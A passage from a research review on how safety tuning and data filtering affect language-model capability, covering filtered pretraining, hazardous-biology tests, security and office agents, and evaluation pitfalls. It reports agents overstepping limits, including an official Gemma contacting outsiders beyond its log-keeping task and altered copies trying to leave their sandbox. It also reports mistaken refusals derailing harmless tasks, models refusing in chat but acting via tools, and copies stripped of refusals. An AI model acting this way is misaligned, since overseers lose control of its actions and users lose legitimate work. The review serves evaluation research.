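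O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more aggressively. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents that appeared to concern hazardous biology. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered and unfiltered ones can be compared as matched pairs that differ in pretraining data but not in amount of training.

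A weaker version of the filter used a second program in the last stage of pretraining to check the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless. This version removed 5.0% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9.4% under the strong filter. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The ordinary model scored only about 50% on the public WMDP biology questions, so the longest-answer trick would have done almost as well. To measure actual knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions of the test:

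- For one, they dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions.
- For the other, they showed the model only the question and measured how probable it found each answer separately, adjusting for length. This stopped it from comparing the options. The version had 1,076 questions.

Filtering lowered scores on both tests, and on the second the filtered models did no better than chance. Unlike the safer models in the refusal studies, the filtered models lack knowledge that their unfiltered counterparts have.

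A lower score on hazardous biology could mean that a filter damaged the whole model, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested 53 MMLU subjects unrelated to biology, along with common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. They found no overall loss on these tests. They measured high-school and college biology separately, because a broad filter is most likely to remove useful material there. The results outside biology don't show whether filtering affected ordinary biology.

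### Absent or only suppressed

The filtered models still scored low after up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant to this kind of training as methods applied after pretraining.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of hazardous text. The two methods performed about equally well at first, but after the models were fine-tuned on ordinary, unrelated text, hazardous knowledge quickly returned in those with circuit breaking and stayed low in the filtered ones. Circuit breaking seems to have suppressed the knowledge, whereas filtering largely kept the models from learning it. A low score on a single test is therefore not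 enough to determine whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge or is only suppressing it.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so they lacked facts but could still read a technical passage and draw an answer from it. Circuit breaking did impair this ability, but no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

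Many models can now search the web, so filtering may offer less protection than a closed-book test suggests. However, the test with abstracts gave the model a passage containing the answer, whereas on a real task a model has to know what to look for and recognise a good source. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that human experts search more effectively in their own field than non-experts do, and reports no known direct test of whether the same is true of large models. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can easily find the information could also read it without a model's help.

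The models were also fairly small and had no conversational training, and the tests covered factual knowledge of biology. It isn't clear how well filtering would work on a much larger model that can infer missing facts from ordinary science, or in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

### Newer open models

The models in the 2025 studies are no longer the strongest open-weight models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model, with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Reflection AI was testing its own model against competitors, but SecureBio supplied the questions and expert reference scores for the main knowledge tests.

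| Knowledge test | Beam | Highest score | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 33% |
| Virology | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 21.1% |
| Work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% |
| Advanced biology, written answers | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 14% |

The first three tests are much harder to pass by guessing than WMDP. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select exactly the correct ones. With four statements and at least one correct, there are 15 possible selections, so a random choice succeeds less than 7% of the time, and with ten statements it almost never succeeds. All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, but the test involved only answering questions and no laboratory work.

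Beam's first place on that test is less meaningful because the top five models scored within one point of each other, which is one question out of 100.

Reflection AI reports refusals separately on the written test. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, and leaving those out raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and its rank from eighth to sixth. If the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, the original score only slightly understates what Beam knows. The other three tests count refusals as wrong answers, so their scores could also be slightly low.

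The models differed far more in their willingness to answer hazardous questions than in their pathogen test scores. On 398 high-risk biology requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while the other ten each refused at most 35.9%. All 13 scored between 48.3% and 61.0% on the pathogen test. Beam had the highest score and the second-highest refusal rate, so a model can know a lot about a subject and still often refuse hazardous questions about it. Beam also answered 97.2% of harmless biology requests, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the others.

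These refusal rates come from single written requests and may not apply to other kinds of tasks. Reflection AI also ran a simulation in which models used software tools to try to get past a DNA-order screening system. Beam refused none of the attempts but scored only 27.9% on average.

The results also describe the models with their safeguards in place. The knowledge scores are probably a better guide than the refusal rates to what a maliciously fine-tuned copy could do, but they don't include any gains from further training.

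Reflection AI also ran a small trial that went beyond question answering. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, ten with help from Beam and ten with help from Kimi K3. Experts graded the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. The company says the trial was too small for statistically significant results. Because every participant had help from a model, the company could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but couldn't measure how much either one helped.

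## Models working as security and coding agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with software carrying out each action it chooses and returning the result. A coding agent might list the files in a project, read one, change a line and run the tests. Safety tuning could make an agent less successful even if it didn't lower scores on single questions, because one refusal can end a long task. If a model wrongly refused a random 5% of steps, it would get through only 36% of 20-step tasks without a refusal.

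Agents also have to write each action in the exact format the software accepts. Altering a model can break this skill, or change the prompts the skill depends on, without affecting the model's knowledge.

### Thirty security tasks

In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared four official chat models with copies that other people had altered to refuse less. They ran the models on 30 small tasks, each built around local code or a report about a known defect. The agents had permission to do the work and stayed inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no outside targets.

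The tasks fall into five types, with six of each:

| Type of task | What the agent has to do | What the automatic check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a defect | Find the file, function and cause | A match with the known answer |
| Reachability | Find out whether the faulty code can run | The required evidence in the record of the run |
| Proof of trigger | Show that the defect can be triggered in the sandbox | Evidence of this, without reusable attack details |
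| Patch verification | Confirm that a corrected version blocks the problem | A run that shows the block, and the relevant fix |
| Report writing | Explain the defect and how to fix it | Impact, evidence and remedy, without reusable attack details |

Each model tried each task five times with different random seeds, for 150 runs per model. The official Gemma 4 31B also repeated its 150 runs with each of two other prompts, bringing the total to 1,500. A program scored each run by checking files, command outputs and the final report, so a confident but wrong report counted as a failure.

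A second score, from 0 to 5, measures grounding, meaning how well the agent tied its answer to the files. The agent gets one point each for reading the expected file, naming that file, naming the expected function or other symbol, naming the type of problem, and giving the expected evidence from the code. The scoring program only looks for fixed pieces of text, so it can miss a correct explanation in unusual words or give points to a muddled one that contains the right terms.

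| Model | Success, official | Success, altered | Grounding, official | Grounding, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The altered Gemma copies did better than the official models, and the altered Qwen and Llama copies did worse. The Qwen and Llama differences are only five runs each. A test that counts only the pairs of runs where one model succeeded and the other failed gives p = 0.18 for Qwen, so that difference could easily be chance. For Llama, the test gives p = 0.06.

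For the two Gemma pairs, this test gives p-values of about 0.00001 and 0.00003, but it treats five attempts at the same task as independent. When David and Gervais compared whole tasks instead, the p-values rose to 0.024 and 0.032. A p-value of 0.032 is about what would result if six tasks favoured the altered copy and none favoured the official one, so the 26B copy's 16 successes probably come from only six tasks. The Gemma difference is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than 150 independent runs per model would provide.

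The altered Gemma 26B also took an unsafe action in 5.3% of its runs, while the official model took none. Unsafe actions include trying to leave the sandbox or reach an outside system. The altered Llama took one in 3.3% of its runs, and the altered Gemma 31B and Qwen copies took none.

### Why refusals don't explain the Gemma gain

Neither version of Gemma 4 31B refused anything or withheld a necessary action in any run, and the 26B runs contained no refusals either, so refusals did not hold the official Gemma models back. When told that the work was authorized, defensive and sandboxed, the official 31B model solved nothing. With a prompt intended to reduce refusals, it succeeded once in 150 runs, the same as with the ordinary prompt.

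Models that refuse requests in chat may not refuse them as agents. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models and found that they often refused unsafe requests in writing but carried them out when they could call a tool. This happened with up to 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. A high refusal rate in chat is therefore weak evidence that refusals will limit an agent. David and Gervais's tasks were also legitimate, which is another reason not to expect refusals there.

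A model could still give less help without refusing, perhaps by being vague about vulnerabilities. To check for this, David and Gervais gave every model 20 ordinary coding tasks, again with five attempts at each, for 800 control runs. Twelve were tasks such as finding a caching mistake or diagnosing a failed test, and eight were short code repairs.

| Model | Coding tasks, official | Coding tasks, altered | Code repairs, official | Code repairs, altered |
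|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The altered Gemma copies lead the official models by even more on ordinary code repairs than on the security tasks. Reluctance to discuss vulnerabilities can't explain why the official models failed at these repairs.

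David and Gervais had set four conditions, all of which had to hold before they would call a difference a security-specific effect of safety tuning:

1. The altered copy succeeds more often in the paired runs.
2. The official model refuses or holds back more often, or leaves out more of the security work.
3. The official model fails at necessary security steps, and not only through poor planning or trouble with the tools.
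4. Ordinary coding tasks show no comparable difference.

Both Gemma pairs meet the first condition but fail the fourth, and the Qwen and Llama pairs fail the first. The second condition is also doubtful for Gemma 31B. There were no refusals or withheld actions, so only omissions in the security work could satisfy it. Evidence for such omissions and for the third condition would have to come from the labels that record why each run failed, but these labels are unreliable. When two language models reviewed 120 Gemma records without seeing the original labels, they chose the same reason for failure in only 37% and 47% of cases.

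The official Gemma scores are also too low to reflect the models' ability. Google DeepMind reports that the official 31B model solves 80.0% of the problems in a version of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the 26B model 77.1%. In an independent test, Vals AI's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), the 31B model scored 53.9% on part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Vals AI used a high reasoning setting, so the conditions may have differed. Still, a model that can fix more than half of those bugs should manage at least one of 20 small coding tasks. Something about how the official model ran in David and Gervais's set-up probably lowered its score.

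### Tool failures

The software that connects the model to its tools is one likely source of the problem. David and Gervais first used a strict version that accepted only actions in an exact format. The official Gemma models kept listing the same files or wrote actions that the software couldn't read. The researchers then revised the software to put a list of files in the prompt, respond to a repeated listing by opening the first relevant file, and correct two common mistakes in how models saved their reports. All the results above come from this revised version.

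They compared the two versions of the software on ten of the security tasks, using Gemma 4 31B:

| Software and model | Successful runs | Tool failures | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, official | 0/50 | 50/50 | 0.20 |
| Strict, altered | 5/50 | 1/50 | 3.84 |
| With repairs, official | 0/50 | 0/50 | 3.36 |
| With repairs, altered | 10/50 | 0/50 | 4.42 |

With the strict software, the grounding scores suggest that the official model had almost no knowledge of the code. The repairs raised its score by more than three points without changing the model. Some of the improvement may be due to the software, which sometimes chose the file to read, since reading the expected file earns a point. The official model still solved none of the tasks, so tool failures can't fully explain its poor results.

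The strict test also gives reason to doubt that the two versions differ only in their tendency to refuse, because one failed at the tool format in every run and the other in only one. One possible cause is a difference in prompt formatting, which Fafuła found in an altered Gemma 4. An automated post on Hugging Face, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, describes a related fault in Gemma 4's prompt-formatting file, which can feed the model its own earlier reasoning and make it repeat itself. The post reports loops in four of 12 runs with one modified model, and none after a correction. But several third-party copies contain the same fault, and nobody has shown that it affected David and Gervais's runs.

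In Young's 2026 study, another altered copy of Gemma 4 31B did much worse than the original on the programming test HumanEval. The copy tested here did much better than the original on code repairs similar in style to HumanEval. Neither result shows how removing refusals affects Gemma in general.

David and Gervais attributed 124 of the altered Llama's 150 runs to tool failure, compared with 35 of the official model's 150. None of the altered copy's other 26 runs succeeded, while five of the official model's other 115 did (4.3%). At that rate, a model would fail 26 times in a row about one time in three, so we can't tell from these results whether the altered Llama is worse at security work when it uses the tools properly. The results do show that it is a poor agent in this set-up.

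Training can break tool use even when the data have nothing to do with safety. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a test of a 4-billion-parameter model on 400 harmless prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model called a tool on every prompt. Afterwards, it answered 374 of them without calling a tool, and 255 of those answers included a false claim that it had no access to the tool provided. The study attributes this to the public part of the training data, and notes that about 16% of all the training examples began without a tool call. Someone counting refusals could easily mistake such answers for an effect of safety tuning.

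### Tasks that no model could solve

No model solved any of the proof-of-trigger or patch-verification tasks, which make up 12 of the 30 tasks. The altered Gemma 31B succeeded in 21 of its 90 runs on the other 18 tasks, or 23%. In one proof-of-trigger run, it named the right file and function and wrote a convincing report, but it didn't produce the working check the task required.

This is a serious limit, because David and Gervais expected altered copies to have an advantage on tasks that involve building or validating something, which is close to what refusal training discourages. Both versions scored zero on the hardest of these tasks. Even if all 30 attempts at one type of task were independent, a model with a true success rate of 10% would have about a 1 in 24 chance of failing them all. The test could therefore miss a modest difference between the official and altered models, and a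 difference might appear between versions of a stronger model.

The researchers also describe the altered models as "empirical probes, not clean causal counterfactuals", because other people made the models and the researchers ran compressed versions, matching the compression only where possible.

### Agents doing office work

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) gave agents the more ordinary job of reading company documents, summarising them and writing an internal log. Half of the 128 scenarios contained evidence of company wrongdoing, and the other half contained routine material. Each model did 640 runs, five per scenario.

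The paper describes all four comparison models as having had their refusals removed directly, but two are independent fine-tunes. The table separates the two kinds. Its last two columns show how often the agent contacted someone outside the company, such as a regulator or journalist, when the documents suggested wrongdoing.

| Model | Comparison model | Log written, official | Log written, comparison | Outside contact, official | Outside contact, comparison |
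|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Refusals removed | 98.9% | 93.0% | 43.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Refusals removed | 97.3% | 74.8% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Fine-tune | 89.4% | 95.5% | 27.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tune | 83.9% | 85.0% | 17.5% | 18.4% |

Both copies with their refusals removed completed the log less often than the official models, while the two fine-tunes completed it slightly more often. With only two pairs of each kind, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the other evidence that altering a finished model can damage it. The score records only whether the agent wrote to the log, not whether the summary was good, so Qwen's 22.5-point drop looks more like a loss of reliability with tools than a loss of knowledge.

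Official models can also do more than their instructions allow. The official Gemma contacted outsiders in 43.4% of the wrongdoing runs, although its job was only to keep a log. Some people would approve of that, but a company using the agent might not, and a test that counts only refusals would miss it. Removing refusals didn't consistently make agents stick to their instructions. In the wrongdoing scenarios, the overall rate of unauthorized action fell in the Gemma and Mistral comparisons and rose in the other two. The exact rates call for some caution because the paper gives the official Llama's overall rate as 49.4% in one place and 45.2% in another.

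### Refusal habits in harmless tasks

A tendency to refuse can lower an agent's score even when its abilities stay the same. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers put examples of refusals into the prompts of seven models, without changing their parameters, and then gave them legitimate tool-use tasks. Scores fell by an average of 4.3 points on one test and 2.4 on another. Llama 3.1 8B lost 8 points on the first test and 20 on the second. Without it, the average score on the second test would have risen by about half a point. The tendency to refuse seems to carry over to harmless work in some models but hardly at all in others.

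Training against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, can have a larger effect. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models with this training failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the model without it. The agents hadn't yet read any outside material, so they were reacting to the task itself. When an agent refused a harmless step, the software retried and got the same refusal, and the share of tasks that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%. But this training teaches models to distrust instructions from certain sources, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. The figures show how quickly mistaken refusals can ruin a long task, but they don't measure how often ordinary safety tuning causes them.

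### Training agents to be careful

Refusing is often the wrong response for an agent. For example, a user might legitimately ask it to increase a patient's medication but forget to give the new dose. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) mostly studies requests of this kind, using 144 multi-step tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Plaut gave four open-weight chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters preference training for safety, helpfulness or both. Other models scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness.

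Safer agents were consistently less helpful. Across the training runs, changes in safety accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in helpfulness. Training on both together didn't avoid the trade-off, even though an agent can earn full marks for both by looking up the missing information and then acting safely.

A lower helpfulness score after safety training isn't necessarily a loss of capability. In the medication example, Qwen 2.5 7B originally guessed a dose and scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. It could presumably still have filled in the form, and most users would rather be asked for the dose than have the model guess it.

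The order of training also mattered. Plaut measured how much of the gain from helpfulness training survived later safety training:

persistence = (H₁ − H₂) / (H₃ − H₂)

Here H₁ is the helpfulness score after helpfulness training and then safety training, H₂ is the score after safety training alone, and H₃ is the score after helpfulness training alone. A value of 1 would mean that the whole helpfulness gain survived. The averages were 0.11 and 0.04 under two training settings, and neither was clearly different from zero. When safety training came first, 84% of the safety gain survived the helpfulness training. The loss of helpfulness resembles the losses in reasoning models that received safety training last. But Plaut used one benchmark and one training method, and hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

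Two other studies found that agents became both safer and better at harmless tasks. In *ToolHazard* (2026), Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters completed more ordinary tasks after training to resist attacks. An agent earned the full reward only if it finished the task without letting an attacker take control, and an agent that did nothing failed. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 agent's accuracy on a harmless multi-step test rose from 21.0% to 28.5% after safety training. The agent gained only one or two points when a necessary tool or piece of information was missing.

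The gains may come from practice at completing tasks rather than from the safety content. *ToolHazard*'s training data, for example, also included agents completing tasks with no attack. Testing this would require a comparison agent with the same amount of practice on harmless tasks but no safety training.

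## Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

In the agent tests, prompt formatting and tool software changed models' scores even when their safety tuning stayed the same. Every study design in this field has similar problems. Many of these problems bias scores in a predictable direction, so a reader can often tell whether a reported gap is probably too large or too small.

### Recipes, altered copies and side effects

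When different teams train two models, the one with better post-training usually scores higher, whatever its safety tuning. This can distort the comparison in either direction, and it probably favoured the official Qwen3 over Hermes 4 in maths. Training order can also affect capability, even when the data is the same. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Training on harmful requests first substantially reduced general capability, while training on unanswerable questions first preserved it. A fair comparison therefore needs two models trained on the same number of examples in the same order, with ordinary examples replacing the safety ones in one of them.

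People who download an altered model often don't know what the uploader did to it. *ToolAlignBench*, for example, described two independent fine-tunes as models with their refusals removed. Extra training on maths or code could hide damage from the alteration, and a different starting model could raise or lower the score. Researchers can compare the copy's parameters with the official ones to see how much changed. They can also use the two models' responses to predict whether they are related, which *LLM DNA* (2025) did correctly 92–93% of the time with the usual chat formatting. But knowing that two models are related doesn't reveal what training the copy had, so it is safer to use copies with a complete record of how they were made.

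Altering a copy of a model to remove its refusals can also damage other skills, as it did with Yi 1.5 9B, which got worse at school maths. Anyone who treats the damaged copy as the model without safety tuning will then underestimate how much capability safety tuning removes, or conclude that safety tuning helps. A useful control would be a second copy, changed by a similar amount in a way unrelated to refusals. If its score fell as much, the missing refusals would not be the cause.

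### Prompts and marking

A model's score can depend on the harness, the software that gives it questions and marks its answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four chat models on 200 questions from each of seven tests, in five formats. The average gap between a model's best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 76.3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4. Phi-4 scored 0.7% in one format because it usually put its answer inside a code block that the harness couldn't read. A limit of 24 tokens per answer probably exaggerated the gaps, since one format asked for reasoning before the answer.

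How answers are marked can matter just as much. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's output, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Including worked examples in the prompt doesn't reliably make scores stable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that an earlier study that included such examples found gaps of up to 76 points between slightly different prompt formats for Llama 2 13B.

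Chat-style tests put base models at a disadvantage. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when prompts used chat formatting. Text-completion tests can favour the base model instead. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared a base model completing text with its chat version answering through a chat interface. The base model scored 0.116 higher on factual recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the chat version had a detailed prompt with worked examples. This comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of the interface.

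No single prompt format is fair to every model. Chat formatting lowered maths accuracy for all six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), but raised Llama 3.1 8B's validity score for judging CVs from 0.62 to 0.78 in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026). Testers should therefore try several formats on both models and publish the range of scores. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used 12 prompt templates and had a language model compare each response with the correct answer, which avoids penalising unusual formatting. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) had a small model extract the final answers without seeing the questions, so that it couldn't solve the problems itself.

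### Refusals counted as errors

Counting refusals as wrong answers lowers the safety-tuned model's score and exaggerates how much capability safety tuning removes. This is why the ordinary gpt-oss scored about 0% on long-form questions about biological threats. Reporting a range is more informative. The model in the earlier example refuses 10% of questions and scores 63%, so its score without refusals must lie between 63% and 73%.

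*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) includes a comparison of two closed models on a test of factual knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On one group of questions, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% and the older model 15%. The paper calls this a "silent tax" of safety tuning, but the older model often bluffed, so Sonnet 4 may have learned not to guess. Evaluations need to label refusals of dangerous requests separately from admissions of ignorance.

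Multiple-choice tests largely avoid refusals, but they show little about how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that when the answer options were removed, models refused many questions about hazardous subjects that they had answered correctly with the options. A study therefore needs separate tests for knowledge and refusals.

### Compressed weights

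Developers usually release parameters as 16-bit numbers, but people who run models on their own computers often download compressed copies that use three to eight bits per parameter. Compression can lower a model's score, so comparing an official model at full precision with a compressed altered copy can make the alteration look more harmful than it is. Fafuła's pilot had a similar problem.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in 13 compressed formats. Each range covers all the formats at that precision.

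| Bits per parameter | Formats | GSM8K | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 1 | 77.6 | 69.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 77.5 | 69.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 75.7–79.1 | 69.0–69.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 75.7–77.4 | 68.0–69.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 68.3–74.1 | 65.5–68.8 |

The harshest quantization format lowered the school maths score by 9.3 points, more than removing refusals did for any of the 13 models tested in 2024. Losses at four bits were small for this model, but *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found substantial losses at four bits for some models and negligible losses at eight bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found larger losses on reasoning tasks than on general tests, especially for small models.

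Compressing both models to the same number of bits isn't quite enough for a fair comparison. Singh compared two 4-bit methods that use a sample of text to decide how to compress the model. Changing only that sample reversed the ranking of the methods in five of eight comparisons. Researchers should test both models uncompressed, or compress both with the same method and sample.

### Leaked test questions

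A model that saw the test questions during training can remember answers instead of working them out. Two models that share a base model may both have seen the same questions. If safety tuning then weakens one model's reasoning, that model may still remember the answers, so its score could hide the loss. If the two models come from different teams, the one that saw more of the test has an unfair advantage.

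*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open-weight base models for leaked benchmark questions by letting them keep writing after they had answered a question. Some reproduced other questions from the same test, with the answers. On GSM8K, the share of questions reproduced this way ranged from 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base to 80.1% for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

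This correction can overstate how much the leak helped, because a model may be able to solve a leaked question without having seen it. ERNIE's published GSM8K scores imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 87% of the others. That gap of about 5 points is far smaller than ERNIE's 74-point drop under the correction suggests, although some of the other questions may also have leaked undetected.

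Test content can also leak into post-training data, so a chat model may have learned some that its base model didn't. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output appeared to include hidden marking rules in nine of 63 agent tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) notes that outsiders usually can't check for leaks directly because developers rarely disclose their training data.

New or rewritten questions are a better solution. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of memorisation on 21% to 78% of GSM8K samples in four small models, but none on a version of the test that gave the arithmetic operations new meanings.

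### Longer answers and selective reporting

A language model judge may rate a longer answer higher even if the extra text adds little. Safety tuning could raise or lower a model's rating this way, because refusals are short but warnings and explanations add length. This bias may have hurt the English results of Yoon and colleagues' altered Gemma copy.

One correction for answer length estimates how often each model would win if both wrote answers of the same length. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports this length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval 2. The correction can go too far, because some longer answers are more useful. Tests with checkable answers don't need this correction.

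People who promote a model can also choose which tests, settings and training runs to publish. Uploaders of altered copies and developers of new safety-training methods both have a reason to report no loss of capability. If scores follow a normal distribution, publishing only the best of five runs would raise the reported score by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. For Tülu's 70-billion-parameter models, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, that would add about 1.5 points.

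Testing many skills also makes chance findings more likely. If tuning hasn't changed a model's capabilities, 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends correcting for this when comparing several models. Researchers can also choose their main tests in advance, publish every run and release the answer to each question so others can check the result.

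### Sampling error

Even if none of these problems applied, two equally capable models would rarely get exactly the same score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that its designers could have used. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so a score near 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,319), or about 0.83 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, about 1.17 points, and a 95% margin of 1.96 times that, or about 2.3 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the same calculation for two scores near 50% gives a margin of about 25 points, and a ten-point fall is weak evidence of a difference in capability by itself.

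This calculation assumes that the two scores are independent, as if each model had answered different questions. When both answer the same questions, many are easy or hard for both models, and only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If those make up a share d of the test and the scores are close, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

SE of the difference = √(d / n)

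If two models each scored 90% and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18% of the questions, with one right and the other wrong. Singh found that compressed models typically disagreed with their originals on 7.7% of GSM8K questions. At that rate, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models' scores shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.5.

Averaging results over several attempts at each question also helps, because a model's answers often vary between attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimated the smallest significant difference between two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems.

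| Comparison | One answer per problem | Averaged over many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired by problem | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Even a paired comparison can detect only large differences when the test is very small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that error bars based on a normal distribution are unreliable when there are few questions. An exact alternative, McNemar's test, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If five of 30 problems favour one model and none favour the other, the p-value is 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. At least six would have to favour the same model, with none favouring the other, which is a difference of 20 percentage points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this test.

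Scores are also less certain when a benchmark's questions are related. DROP, for example, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. With errors that large, Tülu's 1.9-point gain on DROP from safety data could easily be chance. Translations of the same question are also related, which matters for multilingual comparisons such as the one by Yoon and colleagues.

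### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce models with different abilities, because the random seed affects the order of the examples and some of the starting values. Even if a very large test showed convincingly that one model was better than another, repeating the training with a different seed might reverse the result.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was more than twice the 3.4-point sampling error they give for a test of that size. In the worst run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain part of the lower score.

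Tülu's 8-billion-parameter models varied much less, with average scores within 0.3 points across five seeds. Averaging scores over several tests reduces the variation, and a larger training set can too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a standard deviation over five seeds of about four points on one language task and under 0.3 on another that had far more data. Researchers therefore need to measure the variation for their own recipe before deciding how many runs to do.

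Refusal rates also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with five seeds, and the model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A single pair of models could therefore misrepresent the effect of safety examples on refusals as well as on capability.

### No significant difference

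A small or noisy test can find no significant difference between two models even when one is much worse, yet studies often conclude from such a result that the models are equally capable. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared three agents with their compressed 4-bit versions and found no significant difference at any size. But for the 4-billion-parameter agent, the result was compatible with the compressed version being as much as 17.3 points better.

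To test whether two models are equivalent, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a loss beyond the margin and the other a gain beyond it.

Suppose researchers compare a matched pair and choose a margin of two points in advance. The table shows invented results for a long test and a short one.

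| Result | 1,319 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only without safety examples | 52 | 8 |
| Correct only with safety examples | 45 | 7 |
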